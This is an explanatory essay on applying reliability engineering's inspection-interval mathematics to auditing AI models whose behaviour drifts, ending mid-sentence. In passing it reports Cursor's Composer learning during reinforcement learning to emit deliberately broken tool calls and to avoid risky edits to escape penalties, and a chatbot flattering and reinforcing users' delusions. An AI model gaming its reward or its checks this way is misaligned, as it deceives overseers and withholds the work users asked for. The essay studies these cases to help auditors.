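# Inspection-interval theory from reliability engineering and the auditing of drifting AI models

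## What an inspection interval is, and what drifts in an AI model

Inspection-interval theory is the branch of reliability engineering used to decide when a part that has passed inspection must be inspected again. The part may fail if mechanics wait too long, but inspecting it too early means taking working equipment out of service only to find nothing wrong. The inspection interval, usually written τ or T, is the time or use allowed between inspections.

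AI developers and auditors face a similar question. They test a model before release, but its behaviour can change afterwards, for reasons ranging from a deliberate update to a new kind of user. Such change is called drift, whatever its cause. The counterpart of the mechanic's inspection is an audit, a planned examination of a model's behaviour or internals against a stated standard. It is less clear whether the mechanic's arithmetic carries over, because a developer can replace a model overnight and keep the same name, while a replacement aircraft part has its own serial number.

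A hospital's standby generator has failed when it can no longer do its job to a stated standard, such as reaching full power within ten seconds of a mains cut. ReliaSoft's *RCM Background*, a help page for reliability software, gives the example of a hydraulic system that should deliver 3,000 psi. It counts any pressure above 3,200 or below 2,800 as a failure, so a pump that still runs may already have failed.

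The failure rate, written λ when it is constant, is the chance per unit of time that an item fails, given that it has worked so far. If a hospital group owned 200 working generators and 10 of them broke down in a year (assumed figures), the rate would be about 0.05 per generator per year. Many of those breakdowns would be hidden failures, which nobody notices in normal operation. If the starter battery dies in an idle generator, the hospital finds out when a mechanic tries to start the engine or when the mains power fails. Engineers call the mains failure a demand, meaning an occasion when the protective function is needed.

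AI models rarely come with a standard as definite as 3,000 psi. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that regulators have written some measurable rules for fairness, while much safety work still assumes that people will know unsafe behaviour when they see it. Without a standard, an auditor can show that a model has changed but not that it has failed.

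### The four scheduled tasks

Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French technical encyclopaedia, dates the first maintenance rule for commercial aviation to the 1930s. The rule required airlines to overhaul instruments "at adequate intervals" but didn't specify a number, so airlines set their own age limits. Overhaul at a fixed age remained the standard method until the 1960s, in the belief that more frequent overhauls gave more protection.

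Two maintenance managers at United Airlines undid much of that belief. Nowlan and Heap (1978), in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, described a method for choosing maintenance tasks by asking what each one does for safety and reliability, and at what cost. They had concluded, as the Whole Building Design Guide recounts, that a policy resting only on a maximum age would do little or nothing to the failure rate, wherever one set the limit. In their scheme a mechanic can do only four types of scheduled work:

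1. Inspect an item to detect a developing fault.
2. Rework the item before it passes a maximum age.
3. Discard the item before it passes a maximum age.
4. Inspect the item for failures that have already happened without the operating crew noticing.

On the generator, these would be measuring the battery's voltage, overhauling the engine after a set number of hours, replacing the battery every few years whatever its condition, and starting the machine to check that it works. An AI developer could do something like each. Watching a behavioural measure for gradual worsening corresponds to the voltage reading, and probing for a dangerous behaviour that no user has yet triggered corresponds to the test start. Retraining a model at a set age would correspond to rework, and retiring it to discard, but these make sense only if age itself makes failure more likely, which the airline experience had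 put in doubt even for machinery.

Nowlan and Heap add that for many items no preventive task is applicable, and that an applicable task is very often not effective and should be removed from the programme. It can therefore be reasonable never to inspect again. Running an audit every month doesn't help if the audit can't detect the fault in question.

### Which clock to count on

Airlines measure inspection intervals in calendar time, running hours and flight cycles, a cycle being one take-off and landing. The useful measure is the one that increases as damage accumulates. Pressurising the cabin strains a fuselage about once per flight, however long the flight lasts, so cycles suit fatigue cracks. Corrosion continues while an aircraft is parked, so it needs calendar time. Running hours would be a poor measure for the generator. If it runs ten hours a year (an assumed figure), the count barely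 rises while the battery goes flat and the fuel degrades.

The interval between audits of an AI model can be measured in at least four units: days, requests served, updates and training steps. An update is any deliberate change to the model's weights, instructions, memory or serving software, so the number of updates is the number of times someone may have altered the model's behaviour. Training steps give a finer measure of how much learning has happened between audits. Requests measure exposure. For example, if a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests and serves ten million requests a day (both figures assumed), it will give about ten such answers a day even if it hasn't changed.

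Most of these clocks are visible only to the provider. An outside auditor who cannot see updates or training steps can use only calendar time and whatever the provider chooses to announce.

### Five ways a deployed system drifts

In the simplest case, a provider changes the model it serves under a fixed name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) gave an early demonstration by testing whether the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models could tell if each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Half of the numbers were prime and the June GPT-4 called nearly every number composite, so its score was close to chance. It also no longer wrote out its working when asked to. This looks more like a change in how it answered than a loss of arithmetic ability, but software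 that relied on the March behaviour would have broken either way.

A more recent study, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), found a change in behaviour that matters for safety. It used 20-turn conversations in which a second model played a user sliding into conspiratorial or delusional thinking, and compared results from early October 2025 with a mid-August benchmark run that had used the same 14 opening prompts and the same model name, gpt-5-chat-latest. In August, the model showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour (flattery, escalation, reinforcing the delusion) as good behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting help. By October, the ratio had reversed, by about the same order of magnitude. A difference in test procedure would probably also have shifted the results for OpenAI's older GPT-4o, but those hardly changed between the two dates. The findings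 of an audit of gpt-5-chat-latest in either month would therefore not have held in the other.

Fine-tuned variants, which are copies of a model trained further for a particular purpose, add to the number of models to audit. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its model on an open checkpoint from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*. *Models & labs*, from the news feed AIAIAI.FYI, reports that Cognition also started from a Moonshot base for its SWE-2.1 coding model. An audit of the base model does not establish how such variants behave, though neither case is evidence that anything went wrong.

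There is experimental evidence that further training can do harm. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. Harmful advice moved the models towards self-interested answers and compliance with harmful requests far more than correct advice did. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers showed almost no shift until 90% of the training data was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights produced answers that shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a change of setting can expose drift that was already in the weights. Kaplan induced the drift on purpose, so the experiment does not measure how common it is in commercial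 variants.

A model's weights can also keep changing while it is in use, which is called continual learning. The best-documented product that does this is again Cursor's. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a loop of reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward. The loop collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model, turns the users' reactions into a reward signal, adjusts all the weights, tests the result for regressions and deploys it. Each cycle takes about five hours, so a 30-day month could produce up to 144 versions, and a monthly audit would examine one of them.

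The same post reports two drifts. Composer learned to emit deliberately broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training pipeline discarded those examples and the model avoided the penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it was not penalized for code it had not written. While this went unchecked, its rate of editing fell steeply. Jackson and colleagues credit monitoring with catching the second problem, and they fixed both by changing how they computed the reward. For a system like this, it is far better to measure inspection intervals in updates or training steps than in days.

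Stored memory and instructions can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested this with agents, models that carry out tasks using tools, whose weights stayed frozen. On 23 of the tasks it lists, with four attempts at each, Mistral Large succeeded in 2 of 92 attempts on its own and in 22 with a store attached. The gains were uneven. Claude Sonnet 5 passed one task in three of four attempts unaided and in none with added instructions. With so few attempts, that loss may be chance, but it is the kind of local failure that a rising average conceals. Elapsed days matter little here, so the auditor would want to count entries written to the store instead.

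Finally, everything inside the system can stay fixed while its users or inputs change. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied models for predicting maintenance at Bosch across 25 product configurations over five years. Each new configuration brought data that the earlier models had not learned from. Continual learning handled this by letting the weights change. It gave better predictions and cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% against the alternatives, though the risk of "forgetting" older configurations had to be managed. For language models, the shift is usually less distinct than a new product line. Vadlamani and colleagues list unintended uses and users who adapt to a system's outputs, and no counter on the provider's servers registers either change.

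### How far products already learn in use

How urgent this is depends partly on how many deployed models learn by changing their weights. Most chatbots still do not. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a model it did well in a chat leaves its weights unchanged, and that developers make that kind of adjustment in large batches before deployment. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, also distinguishes memory features, which are widely used, from weight changes after deployment, which it classes as research.

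That second half now looks slightly out of date. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a vendor's collection of cases, the online-shop company Shopify, like Cursor, runs a loop that uses production experience to update a model's weights. Shopify's model writes queries in GraphQL, a language for requesting data from a software interface. Radical Ventures, an investor in the company Writer, describes models there that periodically incorporate recent insights into their weights. In industrial machine vision, Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) lists a continual-learning feature from MVTec as an ordinary software product. Vendors and investors have reasons to exaggerate, but Cursor's account is specific enough, including about its own failures, to show that the practice exists.

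Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a newsletter piece, counts more than 20 startups whose core business involves some form of learning from use. It expects memory and revised instructions to spread first, because they take few resources and are easy to reverse, and weight changes to take hold where volume is high and feedback is clear. Coding and Shopify's queries both fit that description. None of the product accounts describes a general-purpose chatbot whose weights change in the middle of a conversation. Cursor's loop still produces separate versions and tests each one before release, so an auditor can refer to a specific version. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) starts from the engineering problem that arises without such versions. Test reports and outside sign-offs refer to one exact set of weights, so they no longer apply to the running model once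 those weights change.

### What the calculation needs

However the interval is measured, calculating it requires knowing how often failures arise, how fast they develop, how well an inspection finds them, and what inspection and delay cost. The hospital can estimate all four. Records from similar generators show how often failures arise. A battery may weaken over weeks, whereas a fuel line can split in a second. Starting the engine without load will catch a flat battery but miss an engine that stalls at full power. The hospital can also put a price on an hour of the mechanic's time and on an operating theatre losing its lights.

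The same entries are harder to fill in for AI models. Kirgis and colleagues can place the reversal between two dates less than two months apart, but it may have taken only one night. Kaplan's reasoning model could have passed a test in its default setting even after its weights had been altered. The cost of inspection includes labor, and Kirgis and colleagues needed 2,240 gradings by hand to compare two models in two interfaces. The frequency is perhaps the hardest to estimate, because it rests on a few documented cases, with no count of the models and months in which nothing happened.

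## Failure rates, and whether an AI model has one

Engineers first ask whether a failure rate rises with age, because an age limit prevents failures only if it does. The same question applies to AI models, although "age" can mean several things for a model.

### The hazard function

Let F(t) be the probability that an item has failed by age t, and let f(t) be the density of failures at that age, meaning the share of the original group that fails per unit of time. The failure rate, or hazard rate, is

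h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t))

The denominator is the share of items still working at age t. Suppose a factory installs 1,000 pumps, of which 100 fail in the first year and 90 in the second. Only 900 were still working when the second year began, so the chance of failure was 10% in both years.

When the failure rate is a constant λ, the share still working at age t is 1 − F(t) = e^(−λt). At the assumed rate of 0.05 per year, one of the hospital's standby generators has a 95% chance of getting through its first year and, if it is still working after ten years, the same chance of getting through its eleventh, because a constant rate doesn't depend on age. The mean life is 1/λ, or 20 years, though only 37% of such generators would reach that age.

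To let the rate change with age, engineers usually turn to the Weibull distribution:

1 − F(t) = exp[−(t/η)^k], which gives h(t) = (k/η)(t/η)^(k−1)

Here η is the age by which about 63% of items have failed, and k determines how the failure rate changes with age. The rate falls if k is below 1, stays constant if k equals 1, and rises if k is above 1. With k = 2, an item twice as old is twice as likely to fail in the next hour.

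These formulas show when replacement at a fixed age helps. Compare an operator who fits a new part every T years, n times in a row, with one who leaves a single part in place for the whole nT years. The first operator avoids failure with probability exp[−n(T/η)^k], the second with probability exp[−n^k(T/η)^k]. The only difference is n against n^k, so replacement helps if k is above 1 and harms if k is below 1. With η = 10 years and a new part every year for ten years (assumed figures), the chances of no failure are:

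| Shape k | Same part for 10 years | New part every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (rate falls) | 37% | 4% |
| 1 (rate constant) | 37% | 37% |
| 2 (rate rises) | 37% | 90% |

The 4% arises because each new part is more likely to fail in its first months. When the failure rate is constant, replacing parts at a set age doesn't help, but other maintenance tasks are still worthwhile. For example, starting the generator reveals a dead battery, however old the battery is.

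### The six age patterns

Nowlan and Heap, the United Airlines managers who had questioned overhaul at a fixed age, plotted failure rate against age for the airline's equipment and found six basic shapes.

| Pattern | How the failure rate changes with age | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| A, the "bathtub" | High at first, then low and constant, then a steep rise | 4% |
| B | Constant or slowly rising, then a steep rise | 2% |
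| C | Slow rise with no distinct wear-out age | 5% |
| D | Low when new, then a quick rise to a constant level | 7% |
| E | Constant at every age | 14% |
| F | High at first, then constant or rising very slowly | 68% |

Only patterns A and B have a pronounced wear-out zone, and together they fitted 6% of items. Patterns D, E and F, which have no wear-out zone, fitted 89%. The bathtub curve, which many engineers had thought typical, fitted 4%. According to Reliable's *The Six Failure Patterns*, a guide from a maintenance trade publication, pattern B was characteristic of aircraft piston engines, C of turbine engines, and F particularly of electronic equipment.

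The percentages are shares of item types, so they do not mean that wear-out caused only 6% of failures. They also come from a single airline. Reliable cites a NASA guide that lists the United study alongside a 1973 Swedish study and a 1982 US Navy study. Across the three, random failures made up 77% to 92% of the total, and age-related failures the rest.

The line between a "flat" and a "rising" failure rate is partly a matter of judgement. Reliabilityweb's *US Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* counted a component as wearing out only if its yearly failure rate rose by more than 0.3 percentage points a year and age explained at least 10% of the variation. At 0.3 points a year, a component's yearly chance of failure would take about 33 years to rise from 10% to 20%. Most of the submarine components showed no relationship between age and reliability.

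Data of this kind are also biased, because an airline that overhauls every engine at, say, 2,000 hours has no record of whether engines would start to wear out soon after that. United was extending its overhaul times while it built the curves, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

Nobody has sorted AI systems into curves like these, and the airline's percentages are not evidence about them. But the airline's result is a reason not to assume that an older model needs more frequent audits, because that assumption was so wrong about machines.

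### Early failures, and updates as a kind of maintenance

In pattern F, by far the most common, the failure rate is highest at the beginning. Engineers call this infant mortality. Some units leave the factory with a bad joint or a cracked seal and fail soon after installation, and the units that remain are mostly sound.

Maintenance can introduce new defects. A mechanic who takes apart a working pump may refit a seal badly or install a faulty new part. According to Reliable, Nowlan and Heap warned for this reason that scheduled overhauls can raise the overall failure rate of a complex item that had been running steadily.

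An update to an AI model looks like the same sort of intervention, because there is reasonable evidence that updates can introduce failures. GPT-4's score on the prime-number test fell between two versions, and Cursor's Composer learned to emit broken tool calls during retraining meant to improve it. At least one deployed agent has changed in steps rather than declining gradually.

Infant mortality also requires the failure rate to fall afterwards, and there is little evidence that this happens for AI. A pump with a bad seal fails once and leaves the group, but a model that mishandles one request in a thousand continues at that rate until somebody changes it. Any fall over the following weeks may only be in the rate at which people discover new faults. The true rate will fall too if the provider repairs faults as users notice and report them.

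A proper test of the parallel would plot failures against time since the last update, including updates after which nothing went wrong. Outsiders have rarely had the data to do this. During the 2023 dispute over whether GPT-4 was getting worse, Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* noted that OpenAI had not released benchmark results for every update.

Even so, the parallel suggests another way to write the failure rate. If a provider makes u updates a month and a share q of them introduce a serious fault, new faults arrive at a rate of about u × q a month. Assuming four updates a month, each with a 5% chance of introducing a serious fault, the rate is 0.2 a month, or one fault every five months on average. This rate does not depend on the model's age. Faults caused by changing users or inputs would need a separate term.

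Holding back updates would lower u, but it would also delay repairs.

### Whether software can wear out

An old objection to applying this theory to software is that programs do not wear out. A copy made ten years ago contains the same instructions today, and it fails when an input reaches a design fault that was there from the start. On this view, the failure rate depends on the inputs users give the program, not on its age.

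A running program accumulates state. It may fail to release memory it has finished with, let small rounding errors add up, or run a counter towards its maximum. Its instructions don't change, but its chance of failure rises with running time. Engineers call this software ageing, and they usually deal with it by restarting the program before it fails.

The Patriot air-defence missile shows how simple arithmetic can determine such a restart interval. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, traced a Gulf War failure to the system's clock. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, then converted the count to a decimal number in registers only 24 bits long. The conversion lost precision, and the loss grew with the count. The time was wrong by 0.0034 seconds after one hour of running and by 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours.

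The radar used this time to predict where an incoming missile would appear next, an area called the range gate. On 11 February 1991, the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of continuous running. The system would lose its target at a shift of 50%. Because the shift was proportional to running time, the system would reach that point after 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours.

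Army officials did not work this out. They assumed that nobody ran the system for that long, and on 21 February they sent users a warning about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Four days later, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for over 100 hours. Its range gate was off by about 687 metres, and the battery did not engage an incoming Scud missile, which struck a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

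A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have taken up about 0.3% of the battery's operating time. Restarting once a day would not have been often enough.

Regulators handled a similar fault in the Boeing 787 before it caused an accident. Boeing found in the laboratory that a counter inside each generator control unit overflowed after 248 days of continuous power and put the unit into failsafe mode, probably because a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second runs out after 248.6 days. If an aircraft's four main units had been switched on at the same time, they would all shut down at the same time, cutting off all alternating current whatever the phase of flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore ordered airlines in the Federal Register (2015) to switch off each 787's electrical power at least every 120 days.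 An aircraft that missed one restart would reach 240 days, still short of the overflow, although the FAA does not give this as its reason for the interval.

The FAA put the cost of a restart at $85 per aircraft. Its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) required new software for the control units, at an estimated $425, and let airlines stop the restarts once they had installed it. The same aircraft had other time-dependent faults. A 2016 order had already required restarts because three flight control modules might reset together after 22 days, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020). That directive, issued in March 2020, dealt with a function that detects out-of-date flight data and might stop working after 51 days of continuous power. Pilots might then see old airspeed or altitude readings presented as current, with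 no warning.

These are the steepest kind of wear-out curve, with almost no risk from the cause in question until a known date and near-certain failure after it. Engineers could set an interval because they understood the mechanism and because a restart returned the system to its original state. A language model's weights have no comparable mechanism, since serving requests does not alter them unless the provider has set up continual learning. However, material around the weights, such as a long conversation or a store of memories, can accumulate. Software ageing is therefore a plausible model for an AI system with persistent memory, but a poor one for frozen weights that start each conversation afresh.

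### Models that age while their weights stay fixed

A model can also get worse because the world stops resembling its training data. Vela, Sharp and colleagues made an early attempt to measure this in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022). They defined a model's age as the time since it was last trained on then-current data. They trained four standard types of model, from linear regression to a small neural network, on 32 datasets of hospital delays, flight delays, weather and share prices. They ran 20,000 simulated deployments with random dates, each time training a model on one year of data and testing it on data from some number of days later. They then divided the error on the later data by the error at the time of training.

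Performance worsened with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, but in quite different ways. In some, errors grew slowly. In one, a neural network stayed accurate for about a year and then deteriorated abruptly, while a linear model on the same dataset remained accurate throughout. In others, the typical error barely changed but the gap between good and bad predictions widened, which an average would hide.

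Vela and colleagues chose datasets without sudden changes, so these were not simply cases of a crisis making old data useless. They argue that data drift alone cannot explain the results, since some models coped well with it. How a model ages therefore depends on both the model and the data stream it is used on, so an auditor could not set an inspection interval from the model alone.

Their figures are error ratios, not failure rates. Obtaining h(t) would require defining failure, for instance as a doubling of a model's error, and recording the age at which each deployment fails. The abrupt cases would then resemble pattern B. The models were also small, and each predicted a single number. A language model handles thousands of kinds of request, and its knowledge of current events may become outdated while its grammar does not.

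Medical models show a similar decline. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a review of AI evaluation in healthcare, cites a study that followed four models over two and a half years and 1.83 million records. Their performance declined gradually, most noticeably at one year. The review also cites a simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions, in which a model's influence on treatment made its own predictions less accurate. This could happen when doctors act on a warning and prevent the event it predicted. Such a model would lose accuracy faster the more people relied on it, so days since training would be the wrong measure of its age.

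### Failure during a long task

Another line of research applies the hazard function to AI agents working on tasks, and readers can easily mistake its results for evidence about ageing. It builds on data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR gives agents tasks for which it has measured or estimated how long a person would take. It then reports each agent's time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds 50% of the time.

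Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with task length. If an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human, its success rate decays exponentially with task length. Its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is then a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time. A constant rate also implies that an agent's 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes, this predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

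**Failure during a long task and failure of an ageing model are measured over different kinds of time.** Ord measures minutes of human work within one attempt, restarting from zero with each attempt, whereas Vela and colleagues measure days since training. An agent with a one-hour half-life at release will still have that half-life a year later if nothing changes. The half-life therefore doesn't help determine how many days may pass between audits, but it could help determine how often a person should check the agent's work during a task. With a one-hour half-life, the agent would get through a ten-minute stretch about 89% of the time.

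Ord gave up the constant rate within a year. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (4 February 2026), Ord accepted a new analysis that fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The shape parameter k was below 1 for every model, clustering around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for humans. Read literally, this means an agent's failure rate falls as it gets further into a task. It also means the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time is probably shorter than a half-life calculation suggests, because more of the failures come early.

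The literal reading has a serious flaw, which Ord had mentioned in a 2025 footnote. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant failure rate of 10% per minute and the other half a constant 1%. The average rate starts at 5.5%. After 30 minutes, most attempts at the hard tasks have failed, and the average among the attempts still running is 1.6%. The rate appears to fall even though no task has become safer. The same effect can produce infant mortality in a batch of machines with a few bad units.

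*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's fitted curves, however precisely measured, cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within every task. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant failure rate and let difficulty vary between tasks. A Weibull fit returned a shape parameter of 0.53, lower than the value Ord had found convincing.

Repeated runs of the same task contain the missing information. If the failure rate within a task is constant, the chance of succeeding twice in a row at a one-hour task equals the chance of succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. Zhao therefore measured how much longer a task must be for the chance of one success to match the chance of two successes in a row at the original length. In general, it must be 2^(1/k) times as long. A factor of two indicates a constant failure rate, a smaller factor a rising one, and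 a larger factor a falling one.

This method gave no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. In METR's earlier data release, the factor was below two for all five leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which suggests that the rate rises during the task. In the later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had actually been timed on, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise.

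The method also assumes that repeated runs are independent once the task is fixed, but runs that share a server fault would produce a false rise in the failure rate. Zhao checked this by comparing runs from different batches, which removes only part of the problem. Even a real rise may occur because difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time a human needs, rather than because the agent tires or compounds its mistakes.

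An experiment can avoid some of these difficulties by controlling the number of steps. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) ran nine mostly older or small models through 10,664 attempts at synthetic tasks whose steps a program could check. Averaged over long attempts, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. This doesn't quite support Mittal's conclusion that the hazard rises, because the agents rarely recovered from an error. Attempts that had already gone wrong would pull down the later average even if the chance of a first error never changed.

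Mittal's results on a tool-using task are more persuasive. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time at two and four steps, 87% of the time at eight, and 13% at sixteen. With a constant failure rate, 87% at eight steps would become about 76% at sixteen. The success rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 attempts at each length, but the gap between 76% and 13% is still too large to attribute to chance. Other models' success rates fell less regularly, and across the whole study a constant failure rate was the best fit for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

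Mittal also tried something close to a restart, shortening the agent's history as it worked while carrying some of its state forward. The agent's success rate fell faster with task length than when it kept its full history. Rebooting the Patriot lost nothing useful because the system did not need its accumulated clock count. But an agent's history includes its record of what it has done so far, and clearing that record can cause the failure the restart was supposed to prevent.

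### How many trials a low failure rate needs

Whatever the clock, an auditor has to estimate the rate from observations, and for serious failures there may be none to count. Suppose the auditor runs n independent trials and sees no failure. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

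p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the "rule of three", an auditor who sees no failures in n trials can be about 95% confident that the failure probability is below 3/n. For 300 trials, that bound is 1%. To show that the probability is below one in a million, the auditor needs about three million trials without a failure. A single failure among them raises the bound to about 4.7 in three million, and the auditor must run more trials to reach the target. For a rate per hour, the same rule applies with hours of operation in place of trials.

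Such numbers are hard to reach by hand-grading. If an auditor graded 2,240 independent answers, the number of gradings Kirgis and colleagues made, and found no failures, the bound would still be about one in 750.

Two papers from 1993 set out what this means for software that lives depend on. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered systems that should fail less than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, one computer would need to run for about 340,000 years without failure to show this. Running many computers at once would shorten the test, but it would still take too long to be practical. Butler and Finelli also doubted that engineers could solve the problem by having separate teams write several versions of a program and multiplying the versions' small failure probabilities. The multiplication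 is valid only if the versions fail independently, and testing cannot show that they do at such low rates.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. By their reasoning, someone with no strong prior opinion who has watched a program run for t hours without failure should give it about a 50% chance of running for another t hours without one. A year of clean operation therefore supports moderate confidence in the next year, but very little in the next thousand years. They also considered other evidence, such as good development practice, experience with earlier products and mathematical proof, but did not think it could make up so large a shortfall.

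AI auditors can gather data faster than aircraft engineers can. A chatbot that serves ten million requests a day (an assumed figure) gets through three million in about seven hours. But someone has to recognise a failure when it happens, and the requests must resemble those on which the failure would matter. A million questions about cooking are no evidence of how the model handles requests for help with a weapon. The formula also assumes that nobody is searching for a prompt that makes the model fail, and attackers do search for one.

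### Copies are not separate specimens

A hospital group that runs 1,000 generators for a year gains 1,000 generator-years of experience from machines with different castings, batteries and repair histories. When a provider runs 1,000 copies of a model, they all have the same weights, so any flaw in one is in all of them. The four control units on the Boeing 787 were physically separate but would still have failed at the same instant, because they ran the same software from the same starting time.

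Testing a model on a greater variety of inputs adds much more evidence about it than running the same input again. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. An agent that has passed a task once will probably pass it again, so a second pass adds less evidence than an independent result would.

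A standard correction from survey statistics shows the effect on the rule of three. If an auditor runs each task m times and results on the same task have correlation ρ, then n runs count as roughly n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 100 tasks, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.8 (assumed figures), 1,000 runs count as about 122. If none of them fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 2.5% instead of 0.3%. Running those same 100 tasks a million more times would barely lower the bound.

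Identical copies also make auditing easier, because a fault found in one copy of a model is present in every copy with the same weights and settings. A hospital group that tests one generator's battery, by contrast, learns little about the other 999. The auditor can therefore spend the whole budget examining one copy in depth, and the provider can repair all the copies at once. This works only while the copies stay the same. If users give them different memories, instructions or tools, the auditor has to treat them as separate specimens.

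### What an update does to the record

Each update makes earlier trials less reliable as evidence of the model's failure rate. Strictly, the three million clean trials count only for the old version, and the new one has none. By that standard, testing could never keep up with updates for most products. Composer's training loop can produce a new version about every five hours, and running three million trials in that time would require 167 a second, with a reliable verdict on each.

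The usual reply is that successive versions are similar, so the evidence can be pooled. A statistical method called a power prior pools it partially, by counting each old trial as some fraction a of a new one. The effective number of trials is then a × n(old) + n(new). Suppose the old version passed three million trials, the new one has passed 100,000, and the auditor sets a at 0.1. The effective total is 400,000, and the bound is about one in 133,000. Without pooling, the bound would be about one in 33,000. If the update had changed nothing relevant, the old trials would count in full and the bound would be close to one in a million.

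The conclusion depends on a, which auditors can't estimate from a clean record. If neither version has failed, the record looks the same whether the new version is as safe as the old one or fails ten times as often, but still too rarely to have failed yet. Auditors therefore need some other reason to believe that the versions are alike.

Pooling is easiest to defend when the provider can say exactly what changed and why it should not affect the failure in question. A new date format in the instructions is a better case than another round of reinforcement learning, which adjusts all the weights. The definition of failure and the mix of requests must also have stayed the same. Running both versions on the same inputs can expose a large change quickly, but agreement on a few thousand inputs is little evidence about events that occur once in a million. The auditor must choose the value of a before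 seeing the new results, and must keep bad versions in the record even if the provider has since fixed them, because they are the best evidence of how often its updates go wrong.

An auditor can estimate that frequency, the q in u × q, directly by treating each update as a trial and applying the rule of three again. If a provider made 144 updates in a month and none introduced a serious fault, the 95% upper bound on q would be 3/144, or about 2% per update. At the same pace, that bound still allows for three bad updates in the following month. The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed a bad update.

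## Failures nobody notices

In maintenance engineering, unnoticed failures occur mostly in protective devices, which do nothing until something else goes wrong. A smoke detector is silent when there is no smoke, whether or not it works. A relief valve, which lets gas out of a vessel when the pressure gets too high, may stay shut for years, and a valve that has rusted shut looks just like one that would open.

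Such parts are common. Lienhardt, Hugues and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 40% of the ways a complex industrial system can fail are hidden. Their paper, *Failure-Finding Frequency for a Repairable System subject to Hidden Failures*, came from Airbus and a university in Toulouse. By the same estimate, up to a third of the tasks in a well-planned maintenance programme check whether something has already failed. Engineers call this failure-finding, the fourth type of work on Nowlan and Heap's list. A test start limits how long the generator's dead battery goes unnoticed, though it doesn't prevent the battery from dying.

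### Unavailability under a regular test

Suppose a mechanic tests the generator at a fixed interval τ and, if it has failed, immediately makes it as good as new. At time t after a test, the chance that it has failed is 1 − e^(−λt). Its unavailability U, the share of time during which it would fail if the hospital needed it, is the average of that chance over the interval:

U = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ)

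When λτ is small, e^(−λτ) is close to 1 − λτ + (λτ)²/2, and the formula reduces to

U ≈ λτ/2

The chance of a failure during one interval is about λτ, and a failure at a random moment goes undetected for half an interval on average, so the expected fraction of time spent in undetected failure is about λτ/2.

Since the mean time to failure M is 1/λ, an engineer who knows how much unavailability is tolerable can turn the formula round to get the failure-finding interval:

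τ = 2 × U × M

With the generator's assumed mean life of 20 years and a tolerable unavailability of 1%, the inspection interval is 2 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.4 years, or about five months.

### Adding the demand

A dead generator harms nobody while the mains supply works. An accident needs both a failed protection and a demand, a combination that engineers call a multiple failure. If demands arrive at a rate d and have nothing to do with the state of the generator, a share U of them will find it dead:

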